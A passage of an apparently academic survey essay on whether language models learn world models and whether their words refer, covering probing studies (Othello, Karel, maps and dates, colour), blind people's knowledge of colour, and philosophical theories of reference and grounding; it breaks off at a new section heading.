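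People often say the Othello network learned a *world model*, but they use the term in several ways. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a world model as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. The Othello network seems to meet this standard. A stronger standard requires the network to use the board to plan, and Millière and Buckner say there is no evidence that it plays out possible future moves before it predicts one.

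The network's representation of the board may also be less orderly than the probes suggest. Millière and Buckner cite later research that found a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules that together give reliable predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable, and that this happened more often towards the end. Shortcuts may be enough late in the game, because each empty square is then more likely to be a legal move. Changing the board represented in the activations still changed the network's late moves, so it probably uses both shortcuts and its representation of the board.

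*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) criticises how Li, Hopkins and colleagues intervened. Ideally, they would have changed the represented board at a single stage through which all the information had to pass. Instead, they changed the activations for the latest move at several layers in turn, because later layers could otherwise have recovered the original board from the unchanged activations for earlier moves. The paper nevertheless takes the success of this method as evidence that each layer has its own version of the board, and that these versions vary in accuracy. The result is also not limited to one small network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven language models on the game, and they reached up to 99 per cent accuracy on a measure of how well they had learned the board without labelled examples.

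These results are good evidence that a model can learn about a hidden situation from a sequence of tokens and use what it has learned. But in Othello, the moves and the rules entirely determine the board, so a learner can check a guess about the board against the moves that follow. It can check guesses about written sums in a similar way, but not guesses about what a coconut looks like.

### What a program does between start and finish

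The same question arises for computer programs, which Bender and Koller used as a purer case than the octopus. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) used Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. The programs in the study used only five of Karel's operations: moving forward, turning left, turning right, putting down a marker and picking one up.

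Each of the 500,000 training texts contained five pairs of grids, showing the robot's world before and after a program ran, followed by the program itself. None of the texts showed the world partway through a run. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new sets of grids.

As the model wrote the program, probes used its activations to predict the robot's position and direction at that point in the program, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. A linear probe scored 63.2 per cent across the three questions, and the most powerful probe scored 82.3. These scores alone do not show that the model represented where the robot was, because the activations might have contained only the starting grids and a list of operations, and the probes might have learned to work out the answers from those.

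Jin and Rinard devised a control for this. They kept the activations but gave the operations false meanings. One version swapped left and right, and another reassigned every operation, so that "turnRight", for example, moved the robot forward. They recalculated the robot's path under each set of false meanings and trained new probes to read it from the activations. If the activations contained only a list of operations, the probes should have learned the false meanings as easily as the true ones.

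The false meanings were harder for the probes to learn. Swapping left and right lowered the linear probe's score by 5.9 percentage points, and reassigning every operation lowered it by 10.1. For the most powerful probe, the drops were 1.7 and 6.2 points. This is evidence that the model had learned something about what the operations do, but the drops are modest, which shows why a high probe score needs a control. The probes also shouldn't get all the credit for what they could read under the false meanings. If the activations give the robot's true direction, for example, a probe can often work out the mirror image.

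Jin and Rinard have only indirect evidence that the model used this information. The probes' scores and the share of correct programs rose together in the second half of training, but Jin and Rinard did not alter the activations to see whether the model would then write a different program.

The experiment also bears on the dispute about published tests. Jin and Rinard trained a standard transformer only to predict the next token, and its success supports Julian Michael's reply to Bender and Koller that a learner can discover for itself how to use tests. But ordinary code is a harder case, because tests make up only part of it, while every program in the experiment came with five examples in the same format.

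### Maps and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied how models represent the real world rather than artificial ones. They gave base versions of Llama-2 and Pythia the names of nearly 40,000 places, such as "Caspian Sea", and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They also trained probes to predict the years in which historical figures died, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the dates of newspaper headlines.

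They measured accuracy with R², which compares a probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ is the probe's estimate and ȳ is the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For the largest Llama-2 model, the probe scored 0.91 on places around the world and 0.84 on years of death. It scored only 0.36 on places within New York City, many of which are obscure. More powerful probes scored hardly any better.

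Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the map might come from the probe rather than from the model's activations. If the activations indicated only which country a place is in, the probe could still learn from its training labels roughly where each country is, then put every town in France in the middle of France.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out. For each place, they measured the percentage of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. For the largest model, the figure was 7 per cent when the country was in the probe's training data and 16 per cent when it was not. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents space, because it might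 instead have features for regions that cross national borders. Leaving out a century hardly affected the probes for years of death.

They also found single neurons whose activity varied with place or date. In one of the smaller models, they fixed a date neuron's activity at different values while the model completed sentences about when a famous song, film or book was written. This changed the decade the model predicted, so it uses at least some of this information.

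More recent research has questioned whether any of this requires a language model. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used static word vectors, which, like word2vec's, are the same in every context. On Gurnee and Tegmark's data, these vectors also predicted coordinates and years of death. The language models did better, sometimes substantially. Where the study could examine their advantage, it came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century, and much less from ordering them correctly within a country or century.

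The paper's explanation is that a country's places share associations with its language and institutions, and people from the same era share a vocabulary, but these associations do little to distinguish a country's north from its south. The language models were also better at identifying which person or place a name referred to. Static vectors for specific Wikipedia entries, which removed this ambiguity, matched Pythia-2.8B on places and Llama-2-7B on years of death.

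*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* helps to explain why word counts can produce maps and calendars. In word vectors made from Wikipedia, the months form a ring in calendar order. They still did so when the researchers deleted all the information about how often months occur near each other, because many other words are seasonal. If people write about snow mostly around January and about harvests mostly around September, those words help to put the months in order.

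Training the probe may not contribute much to these results either. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski et al., 2026) finds meaningful orderings in both time and space without a trained probe. It uses a few examples, such as texts of known date, to define a line through the vector space, then ranks everything else by its position along that line.

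These findings make it less likely that language models' maps go far beyond word associations, but they strengthen the case that text contains a lot of geography. They also show that researchers can decode a map from something that doesn't use it, since a static vector is only a list of numbers. The interventions with beakers and Othello are therefore better evidence of what a model has learned than accurate coordinates.

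### Colours, sounds and actions

People often give colour as an example of something one must see to understand. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared language models' representations of colour words with CIELAB, a system that arranges colours by how similar they look to people. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, summarises their results as generally positive. Words with other senses, such as "orange" and "violet", fitted less well. Pavlick counts this in the models' favour if meaning is inferential role, since "orange" also names a fruit.

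In another study, Patel and Pavlick tested whether a few examples could connect a model's colour words to actual colours. They showed the model the names of some colours, along with numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light in each. The largest models could then name new colours well above chance, though far from perfectly. When the examples were the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red, a model could still find the right word for distant colours such as navy. This resembles Michael's story about the octopus who learns the relations among colour words at sea and needs only a few examples on land. But the models received numbers in a text prompt, so the study did not test whether they could recognise a colour by sight.

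Patel and Pavlick did something similar with directions. Pavlick compares the task to being lost in the woods, where anyone who learns which way is north and which is east can work out south and west. Someone who knew only how the directions relate to each other could not point north, because if every direction on a compass turned by 90 degrees, north would still be opposite south, and north-east would still lie between north and east. Even if somebody showed her north, she might confuse east with west, so she would need a second example.

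Marjieh and colleagues extended the comparison to other senses by asking OpenAI's models to rate how similar pairs of colours, musical notes, tastes and other sensations were, using only text descriptions. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six areas tested. The models may have learned some of this from explicit explanations, because many web pages describe the colour wheel and the musical scale. Word statistics also contain information about feelings. The static vectors in *World Properties without World Models* could be used to distinguish sentences about pain from closely matched sentences about other things, and to classify twelve emotions in stories that never named them.

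The fit is worse for bodily knowledge. Xu and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) compared how people and language models rate thousands of words. The models' ratings were close to people's on features that do not depend on the senses or movement, such as pleasantness, but further away on sensory features and furthest on action features, such as how much an activity involves the hands or feet. Models that were also trained on images did better on visual features.

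These results are compatible with Marjieh's. A model might represent orange as closer to red than to blue but give poor estimates of how much people rely on sight or touch when they think about a particular object. People write about how colours relate to each other, but they rarely mention using their hands to open a jar. One would expect such gaps if text carries perceptual information only when people have some reason to write it down.

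### What people born blind know about colour

People who have been blind from birth cannot see colour, so they must learn about it from language and inference. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted adults to sort and compare animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed substantially on everything except colour. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, compare blind people's position to that of a language model, which has no senses but can learn about appearances from text.

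However, the blind participants did not seem to rely mainly on remembered descriptions. If they had, they should have known the most about colour, which sighted people found easiest to put into words. Kim and her colleagues concluded that blind people infer much of what they know about an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Their participants tended to think bats had skin like other mammals but were shaped like birds.

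A later study led by Kim found that blind people also understand how colour works. They often did not know an object's usual colour, but they agreed with sighted people that two examples of the same natural kind, such as a fruit, are more likely to match in colour than two cars. They could apply this to invented objects, so they had not simply memorised facts about familiar ones.

This evidence strongly suggests that people can know something about colour without seeing it, and that language conveys a lot about how things look. But it doesn't follow that language is enough without other cognition. A blind woman who learns that flamingos are pink already knows from touch that objects have surfaces, and that a surface can be rough in one place and smooth in another. She can hear and smell things at a distance, so she has some idea of what it would be to detect a property without touching it.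 She can also ask questions and work out what sighted people are doing when they talk about colours. A text-only model has only text, without this other knowledge to build on. A closer comparison would be a person who learned a language without any senses, but nobody could run that experiment.

Some of what blind people infer about appearance may come from word statistics. In reply to the animal study, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan showed that similarities between static word vectors predicted blind participants' judgements of appearance. Text therefore contains relevant information about appearance, although blind people may have learned it in other ways.

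### Whether text and images lead to the same structure

If a model can learn the relations among colours from text alone, models trained on text and models trained on images might develop similar internal structures. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that they do, and that the similarity increases as models improve. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, words and pictures are both shadows of the same world, and good models of either will recover its structure.

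Huh and colleagues measured the similarity using pictures with captions. They used a language model to find which captions were most alike and an image model to find which pictures were most alike, then checked how much the two lists of neighbours overlapped. Better language models had more overlap with image models. But the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, so the results are stronger evidence of a trend than of nearly identical structures.

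Pavlick and her colleagues tested the idea more directly by using a linear map to connect an image model to a text-only language model. A linear map can stretch and rotate the image model's vectors but do little else. With this connection, the language model could write captions for pictures. The captions were best when the image model had also learned from language, but they were often roughly right even when it had not. For example, the language model mistook a tennis racket for a baseball bat. A linear map could hardly do this unless the two models already grouped things in similar ways. However, the researchers did have to train the map on pictures with captions.

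In 2025 Jha and colleagues built a system that translates one text model's vectors into another's without having seen both models' vectors for any text. This shows that the vectors of different text models can have very similar structures, but most of their results do not involve pictures.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe a study by Schnaus and colleagues that matched words to pictures blindly, using only the similarities within each set. If the image model represents cats as more like dogs than lorries, and the language model does the same for the words, this helps to pair them up. Ten categories allow 3,628,800 possible pairings, few enough for a computer to check them all, and the pairing that best fit the similarities was sometimes completely correct. A faster method correctly labelled 51 per cent of a standard collection of photographs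 in ten categories, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

This is a small version of Bender and Koller's "unfair" test, with English text and unlabelled photographs. They may be right that a learner who sees only one side of a relation cannot work out how the two sides match. But a learner that sees both sides can apparently match some items without being given any answers. This works only if the pattern of similarities is uneven enough to rule out other pairings. Matching ten familiar categories is also far easier than matching a whole vocabulary, and a text-only model receives no photographs.

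Ramidi and Scharp accept that representations trained on different kinds of data share a structure, and they present evidence from sounds, smells and brain activity as well as text and pictures. Some of this evidence is weak. In one study, a language model's word similarities correlated with similarities in listeners' brain responses at only about 0.09. Ramidi and Scharp reject the Platonic conclusion that the shared structure belongs to a fundamental level of reality. They suggest that it might come from the methods researchers use to make the representations, the way human brains process information, or humans' particular environment on Earth.

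The last two explanations are difficult to rule out because people produced nearly all the data. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and they choose cats more often than gravel. An image model trained on their photographs has therefore not learned about the world independently of human interests. But this objection concerns what the shared structure reflects, and a structure that depends on human life might be just what a learner needs to match human words to the things people use them for.

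### The codebook and what it leaves out

Xie and Alanwar describe what text can and cannot provide by comparing language to a codebook, the table that a sender and a receiver share so that a short code can stand for a long message. The word "car" takes up only a few bytes, but it makes a listener think of a box on four wheels. It works like an index number that points the listener to an entry in the codebook, and the picture comes from her own experience rather than from the word.

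On this account, text contains the index numbers and the relations among them, but not the perceptual content of the entries. A model can learn from text which entries are similar and how they combine. Xie and Alanwar say that a model without sensors has to infer the perceptual content from neighbouring entries. This fits the finding that text-only models can learn the relations among colours, and Xu's finding that models do worst on features that depend on the body.

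The line between relations and content is not completely sharp, because people write down some perceptual details. Patel and Pavlick described colours by numbers, and a digital photograph is also a string of numbers that someone could print in a book. The gaps in text therefore depend partly on what people bother to write. People don't normally describe an apple by listing the colour of every point on its surface, so a text-only learner will seldom receive information in that form.

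People also differ in what they mean by a word. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of words such as "penguin" among 100 people, who mostly assumed that everyone else shared theirs. They can still talk to each other about penguins, so communication does not require identical content, but it might require each speaker to have some content of her own. A blind speaker has no visual content for "red" but plenty of content from her other senses for "warm", "rough" and "loud", whereas a text-only model has no perceptual content for any word.

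## Whether a language model's words refer to anything

People can refer to things they have never perceived, as most do when they talk about enriched uranium. A model's lack of perceptual content therefore doesn't settle whether its word "uranium" refers to uranium. Philosophers disagree about whether it does mainly because they disagree about what connects anyone's words to things.

### Glass postage stamps

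One response is that words can have meaning whether or not they refer. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give roughly this argument:

1. Some meaningful expressions have no referent, such as "perpetual motion machine", and others, such as "justice", have none that anyone can point to.
2. What these expressions do have is a role in people's thinking, made up of their connections to other concepts.
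3. People's concepts shape what they write, so a model can learn many of these connections from text.
4. So a text-only model can learn much of what words mean.

Philosophers call the view behind the second step inferential-role or conceptual-role semantics. Piantadosi and Hill apply it to concrete words too, such as "postage stamp". A country could issue clear glass stamps, or stamps larger than a house for huge parcels. Nobody thinks of these when learning the word, yet they would count as stamps because people would pay for them and attach them to things they wanted delivered. For the third step, Piantadosi and Hill compare text to the moon's movements, from which people could build a theory of gravity because gravity produced them.

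A common objection is that if a word's meaning depends on a whole network of concepts, any change to the network could change every meaning in it. Piantadosi and Hill seem to accept that meaning comes in degrees. They say the discovery that water is H₂O enriched the concept of water, which already had meaning. Similarly, the octopus lacks only part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like.

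Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a word's role. But they also claim that having the right relationships between concepts lets someone determine what a word refers to. An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam counts against this stronger claim.

### Three things on a shelf

Suppose a shelf holds a kettle, a cup and a spoon, in that order from left to right. The kettle and the spoon are metal, and the cup is china. The table gives the ordinary interpretation of a few expressions, and another in which every referent has moved along by one:

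| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the kettle" | the kettle | the cup |
| "the cup" | the cup | the spoon |
| "the spoon" | the spoon | the kettle |
| "is metal" | true of the kettle and the spoon | true of the cup and the kettle |
| "is left of" | kettle–cup, cup–spoon, kettle–spoon | cup–spoon, spoon–kettle, cup–kettle |

"The kettle is metal" is true on both interpretations. On the second, "the kettle" refers to the cup, and the cup is one of the things "is metal" now applies to. "The cup is metal" is false on both, because the spoon is not one of those things. This always works, because the names and the predicates move together. If π is the swap, a is any object and F is the set of things a predicate applies to, then

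a ∈ F exactly when π(a) ∈ π(F)

Sentences built from simpler ones with "not", "and", "every" or "some" keep their truth values too. Putnam showed that one can make a swap like this for every possible situation at once. Each sentence is then true in the same situations as before, so it entails the same sentences.

This is the permutation argument. Someone who knew every true sentence about the shelf, and everything that followed from each one, could not tell from that knowledge which interpretation was right. A text-only model has much less to go on, so its knowledge of how words relate to each other can't be what makes "kettle" refer to kettles. The experiments that matched words to pictures by their similarities don't refute this, because they relied on an assumption from outside the text, that words with similar meanings go with pictures that an image model represents similarly.

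A small constraint from outside can greatly narrow what the words could refer to. Suppose something fixes "is left of" to its ordinary interpretation. Only one assignment of the three names then keeps the true sentences true, and once the names are fixed, so is "is metal". Fixing "is metal" instead would identify only the cup.

Such a constraint might come from links to perception and action, which the philosopher Ned Block's version of conceptual-role semantics includes in roles, but Millière and Buckner point out that language models have neither perception nor action in any straightforward sense. David Lewis proposed that some interpretations are better than others because their predicates pick out real similarities. Metal things, for example, have more in common than the members of a set containing one cup and one kettle. Lewis's constraint would not require any cognition from the speaker.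 A third candidate is causal history. Putnam objected that a theory about causes is just more sentences, which someone could reinterpret like the rest. The usual reply, which seems right, is that if kettles caused people to use the word "kettle", they did so however anyone interprets "cause".

The permutation argument does no harm to the more modest claim that roles are a large part of meaning and reference is something further.

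### Peano and the aardvark

On the causal-historical theory, which goes back to Saul Kripke, someone names a thing, other people pick up the name, and each later use refers to that thing because of the chain of uses leading back to it. Suppose a student called Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, and Lucy has heard nothing else about Peano. She has still said something false about Peano, so she must have referred to him.

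Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to machines:

1. What a word refers to depends on the history of its use in a community, and a speaker can know almost nothing about the referent.
2. The words in a model's training text have such histories.
3. A model that takes its words from this text may count as part of the community.
4. So its words may refer to what everyone else's do.

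If this is right, history provides the constraint that the permutation argument showed to be missing. A community could use the swapped language and happen to write exactly the same texts as English speakers. A model trained on its texts could then have the same weights as one trained on ours. On the causal-historical theory, "the kettle" would still refer to a cup in the first model's output and to a kettle in the second's.

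Kripke added that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from, a condition that may exclude machines. A person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, for example, is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention would have to be very slight, perhaps no more than going along with the community, since many speakers couldn't put it into words. They find no clear argument either way on whether a model can have such an intention.

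Other philosophers argue that a word can refer even if the speaker doesn't intend to use it as earlier speakers did. Millière and Buckner report that Koch thinks a model's design can replace this intention, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement and argues that mechanical repetition can pass on reference. Koch's argument seems adequate for established names, because the intention matters for keeping new uses in line with old ones, and training a model to predict text does that too.

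It is harder to explain how names that a model invents could refer to anything. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald compare models to libraries and photocopiers, whose contents get their meaning from human authors. But they note that a model can draw a picture with typed characters and make up names for the picture's parts that no human has ever used for them. They propose that a model has intentions if describing it as having them best explains its behaviour. This would explain how the new names refer, but only by attributing something like cognition to the model.

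Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy answered Mandelkern and Linzen in 2024 with what they called an internalist rejoinder. Internalists hold that meaning depends on what is in an individual speaker's mind. The best known internalist, Noam Chomsky, doubts that words stand in any simple relation to objects. People say that London is foggy, that London elected a mayor, and that London could be rebuilt elsewhere after a flood. No single object easily fits all three descriptions. A causal chain from the name "London" back to the city may therefore explain much less about the word than a chain from "Peano" back to the man explains about his name.

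Mandelkern and Linzen could reply that if history does not give human words their reference, human speakers are no better off than machines in that respect. An internalist will answer that human speakers still have concepts, and that whether a model has anything similar depends on what is inside it.

### What training selects for

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look inside the model, but they too think history matters. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they ask how a model's vectors could be about anything without a person interpreting them. They begin by separating five things that people call grounding:

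- *Referential* grounding connects a word or an internal state to the thing it is about.
- *Sensorimotor* grounding connects a word to perceptions and movements, such as the sight of a football pitch or the movement of kicking.
- *Relational* grounding connects a word to other words.
- *Communicative* grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they understand each other.
- *Epistemic* grounding connects a word to stored information, such as entries in a database.

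Only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. Even a memory of how a football pitch looks needs something to make it a memory of a pitch. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that logical words such as "and" may be an exception, since their meaning may be only their role in inference.

Referential grounding has two conditions. First, an internal state must carry information that the system uses, which probes and interventions test. Second, the state must have the *function* of carrying that information, since otherwise the state could never be wrong. Functions come from a history of selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped animals with hearts to survive. Some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent the scene when an optical illusion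 triggers them where there is no edge.

Models meet the information condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. The function condition is harder to meet, because predicting tokens correctly means matching other text. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two ways training could still give internal states the function of tracking the world.

Their main argument is about training on human ratings. If judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one, training strengthens whatever internal states help the model give accurate answers. Those states acquire the function of tracking the facts, because that is why training kept them. The model can still make plenty of mistakes, but they now count as failures of the states to perform that function.

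The second argument is more tentative, and is the only one that covers text-only models. People can describe the same situation in so many ways that a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. The clearest case is the network that learned to represent an Othello board. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this claim only for limited domains.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a fairly marginal stage of training should decide whether a model's words are about anything, even though models were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive is separate from being meaningful. Many simple animals have internal states that represent things, and a system could in principle produce impressive output that means nothing.

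A more serious difficulty is that judges reward what they believe is accurate. A state that tracks educated opinion gets the same ratings as one that tracks the facts when the judges are right, and better ratings when they are wrong. Training may therefore select for states that represent what people think about uranium. Opinions are also part of the world outside language, so such states might still be grounded, but not in the way the argument was meant to show.

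The same puzzle arises in biology. If a frog's nerve cell fires at flies and occasionally at bees, one could say that it represents flies and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents flies-or-bees and is always right. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries are misguided if a theory of representation is a scientific explanation. That approach may work for the frog, if eating flies kept its ancestors alive. For a model trained on human ratings, it seems to favour the view that the model represents the judges' opinions, because their approval changed its weights. Training in which software checks the answers to mathematical problems avoids this difficulty, but only for subjects that software can check.

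### Bats stuck in windows

Some philosophers deny that a model's output means anything at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue:

1. What an expression means on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's intentions.
2. Language models do not have intentions of the right kind.
3. So their outputs have no meaning.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window. She thinks it is a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Most people would judge that she said something false, although her words would be true if "bat" meant the sports equipment. Her intention seems to have determined which meaning "bat" had.

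Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to unambiguous words. Any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, with a different meaning in each, so something about the speaker has to connect it to the conventions of English. They do not require the speaker to plan this consciously. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and it is enough that her concept of the animal led her to speak.

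Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this to answer the causal-historical theory. Lucy's word "Peano" refers to Peano because she acquired a concept of him from the website and that concept produces her use of the name. If she later called her aardvark Peano, she would need a second concept for that use of the name. Lucy can defer to other speakers because she has concepts like these, and they think a language model has none.

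Their answer to conceptual-role semantics uses an AND gate, an electronic circuit that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. The word "and" follows the same pattern, since "A and B" is true only when A and B are both true. But the ones and zeros in the circuit could equally stand for high and low voltages or for bright and dim lamps. A model that follows the pattern therefore means "and" only if the sentences on either side of the word can already be true or false.

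To explain why people still learn so much from chatbots, Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the output to an ant's trail that happens to look like an English sentence. A passer-by will read the trail as a sentence even if she knows an ant made it. They call this *ersatz meaning*. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, users take the word to mean the animal, because that makes the answer relevant and probably true.

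The second premise is the weak one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning is intended. That is true only of the vector a model starts with. Later layers separate the two meanings, as they do with "mouse". If Sita needs only a separate internal state for each meaning, one of which makes her say the word, a model might have that too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model trained to predict tokens could at most have beliefs about tokens. This argument comes close to the redescription fallacy.

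Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the model's vectors are themselves open to countless interpretations, but so are the cells in Sita's brain. Something has to make one of her states a concept of bats, and if the state's history or function does this, a model may have concepts too. To exclude models, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would need an account of concepts that fits Sita but not a model.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection to comparing models with photocopiers has a similar problem. They argue that a model does not respond to meaning, because it would have learned the same weights and produced the same output if people had written the same texts in a language with wildly different meanings. But a photocopier would also have made the same copies, and they accept that photocopies usually keep their meaning. A more important difference is that a photocopier reproduces what an author wrote,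 whereas a model writes sentences that nobody has written before. A defender of borrowed reference has to say that words keep their references in these new sentences and that English grammar combines them into the meaning of the whole.

### Norms, tablets and tide tables

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, thinks the grounding problem arises only if we assume either that words get their meaning by corresponding to things or that the system thinks in inner symbols, as Jerry Fodor believed humans do. In the second case, the symbols would need meanings of their own.

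Gubelmann rejects the first assumption for all natural languages. He argues that "This is a dog" has a meaning and "tkr br drkg" has none because English speakers have norms for using the first and not the second. These norms also establish what "dog" refers to, so words need no further link to things. People who follow the norms leave patterns in their writing, and a model can learn the norms from those patterns. He rejects the second assumption for language models because he sees no evidence that they contain inner symbols.

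He concedes that such evidence would force him to reconsider, and this part of his argument looks less secure than it did in 2024. According to Millière and Buckner, researchers have since found that a transformer trained on small programs uses its vectors as a kind of memory, where it can look up a variable's value whatever that value is. Whether this amounts to a language of thought is still disputed.

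The best objection to the rest of Gubelmann's argument is that following a norm involves more than behaving in accordance with it. We can ask someone who asserts that Paris is the capital of France for her reasons, and blame her if she is careless. Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé argue that a model makes no such commitment, and that a correction during training changes its weights without giving it a reason. In their view, people use models within the practice of language without the models taking part in it. Gubelmann has some room to reply, because he leaves open whether models *understand* meaning, and words can have meanings in something that isn't responsible for them, such as a phrase book.

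The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz goes further in *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026), arguing that human language does not work by connecting words to things either. He imagines an algorithm that correctly predicts the right-hand side of a lost civilisation's clay tablets from the left. Language models show that human language can be continued in much the same way. Barenholtz argues that meaning comes from the role language plays in producing more language, mental images and coordinated action.

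A record can be predictable and still be about something. Suppose a harbour master writes down the height of every high tide. After a few years, a program could continue the figures very accurately without access to the sea. The figures would still be measurements of the tide, and they would be predictable because the tide is. The success of language models shows that a system can produce fluent language without contact with the things it describes. It does not show that the people who wrote the training text had no such contact, or that this contact played no part in giving their words meaning.

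### Borrowed grounding

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), Floridi, Jia and Tohmé conclude that models avoid the grounding problem without solving it. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by the arrows between them, to compare two routes from a question to an answer. On one route, a person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, she types a prompt, the model produces a string, and she interprets the string. Let h be her situation, including what she knows and wants to find out. The model's answer is sound if

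P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

The left side is the set of claims she reads in the model's output, and the right side is the set of claims she could have drawn from the reliable texts. When an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, it made a claim that the company's documents did not support, so the condition failed. A model that repeats an error from the reliable texts is still sound, because the condition compares the model with human sources and not directly with the facts.

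In the diagram, an arrow standing for experience leads from people to the world, but no such arrow leads from the model. The user takes the last step on the model's route, from strings to claims about the world. Floridi and colleagues say that a model learns that people *say* Paris is the capital of France, and they call its success parasitic on writers who had already connected their words to things.

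The diagram makes this position clear but does not prove it, because Floridi and colleagues chose which arrows to draw. Coelho Mollo and Millière would add an arrow from the model's internal states to the world, running through the people who wrote the text and rated the answers. Floridi and colleagues accept that this indirect connection exists but deny that it gives the model any grounding of its own.

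People also borrow words, as the case of uranium shows. But a person who picks up "uranium" from a newspaper has seen metal and felt heat, so her borrowed words rest on others that she has connected to things herself. A text-only model borrows every word. Whether that matters depends on how reference works. If each word has its own causal chain, borrowing all of them is no worse than borrowing one. If borrowed words depend on a base of experience, a speaker without that experience cannot use them to refer. The first view seems more plausible for reference alone, because nothing in Lucy's experience helps to pick out Peano. Experience may still be necessary for understanding what is said about him.

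### Where each account needs a mind

The accounts differ in what they require of the model and what they require of the people around it:

| Account | What the model needs | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Piantadosi and Hill | Internal states related to each other in roughly the way human concepts are | Text shaped by their own concepts |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | At most a slight intention to go along with the community | The history that fixes what words refer to |
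| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Internal states with the function of tracking the world, but no intentions or understanding | Text about the world, and ratings |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Concepts and intentions | Conventions, which are not enough by themselves |
| Gubelmann | The ability to pick up patterns of use | Norms |
| Barenholtz | The ability to continue language | Text, but no link between words and things |
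| Floridi and colleagues | Experience and responsibility, which it lacks | All the grounding there is |

Only Hattiangadi and Schoubye, and Floridi and colleagues, require the model to have a mind in any demanding sense. Piantadosi and Hill require something that counts as cognition on modest definitions, and so do Coelho Mollo and Millière if representing counts as cognition. Mandelkern and Linzen, and Gubelmann, attribute nearly all the cognition to the human community, while Barenholtz's account of how language works requires no cognition that connects words to the world. None of these accounts conflicts with *mindless training*, the claim that the learning procedure is not itself a cognitive process. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account relies on a selection process that requires no thought.

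Experiments could settle some of the disagreements. Researchers could find the internal states that distinguish the two kinds of bat, swap them, and check whether the model then writes about cricket instead of caves. If it did, Hattiangadi and Schoubye could no longer say that nothing in the model selects one meaning over the other. To test whether training on ratings leads a model to track facts or opinions, researchers could train one on ratings from people who share a known mistake and see whether its internal states come to follow the mistake or the evidence in its training text. They could also test how consistently a model uses a name it has just invented.

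No experiment on a model could show whether borrowing a name requires an intention, or whether a speaker can borrow every word. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an untrained network that happens to start with exactly the same weights as a fully trained model. The two would respond identically to every question and every intervention. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained model's words refer to anything, because only its internal states have a history that gives them functions. But if meaning is conceptual role, both models' words mean the same thing.

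## Learning from images, action and conversation

Children can learn some words by encountering the things they refer to. They hear "kettle" in kitchens, from people who are filling one, pouring from it or telling them to keep away from it. They can see both the kettle and what the speaker is doing, and text alone shows neither. A machine that received the same evidence might learn what words refer to. Whether it would also need a child's ability to interpret other people depends partly on how children use that ability.

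### How children work out which thing a word names

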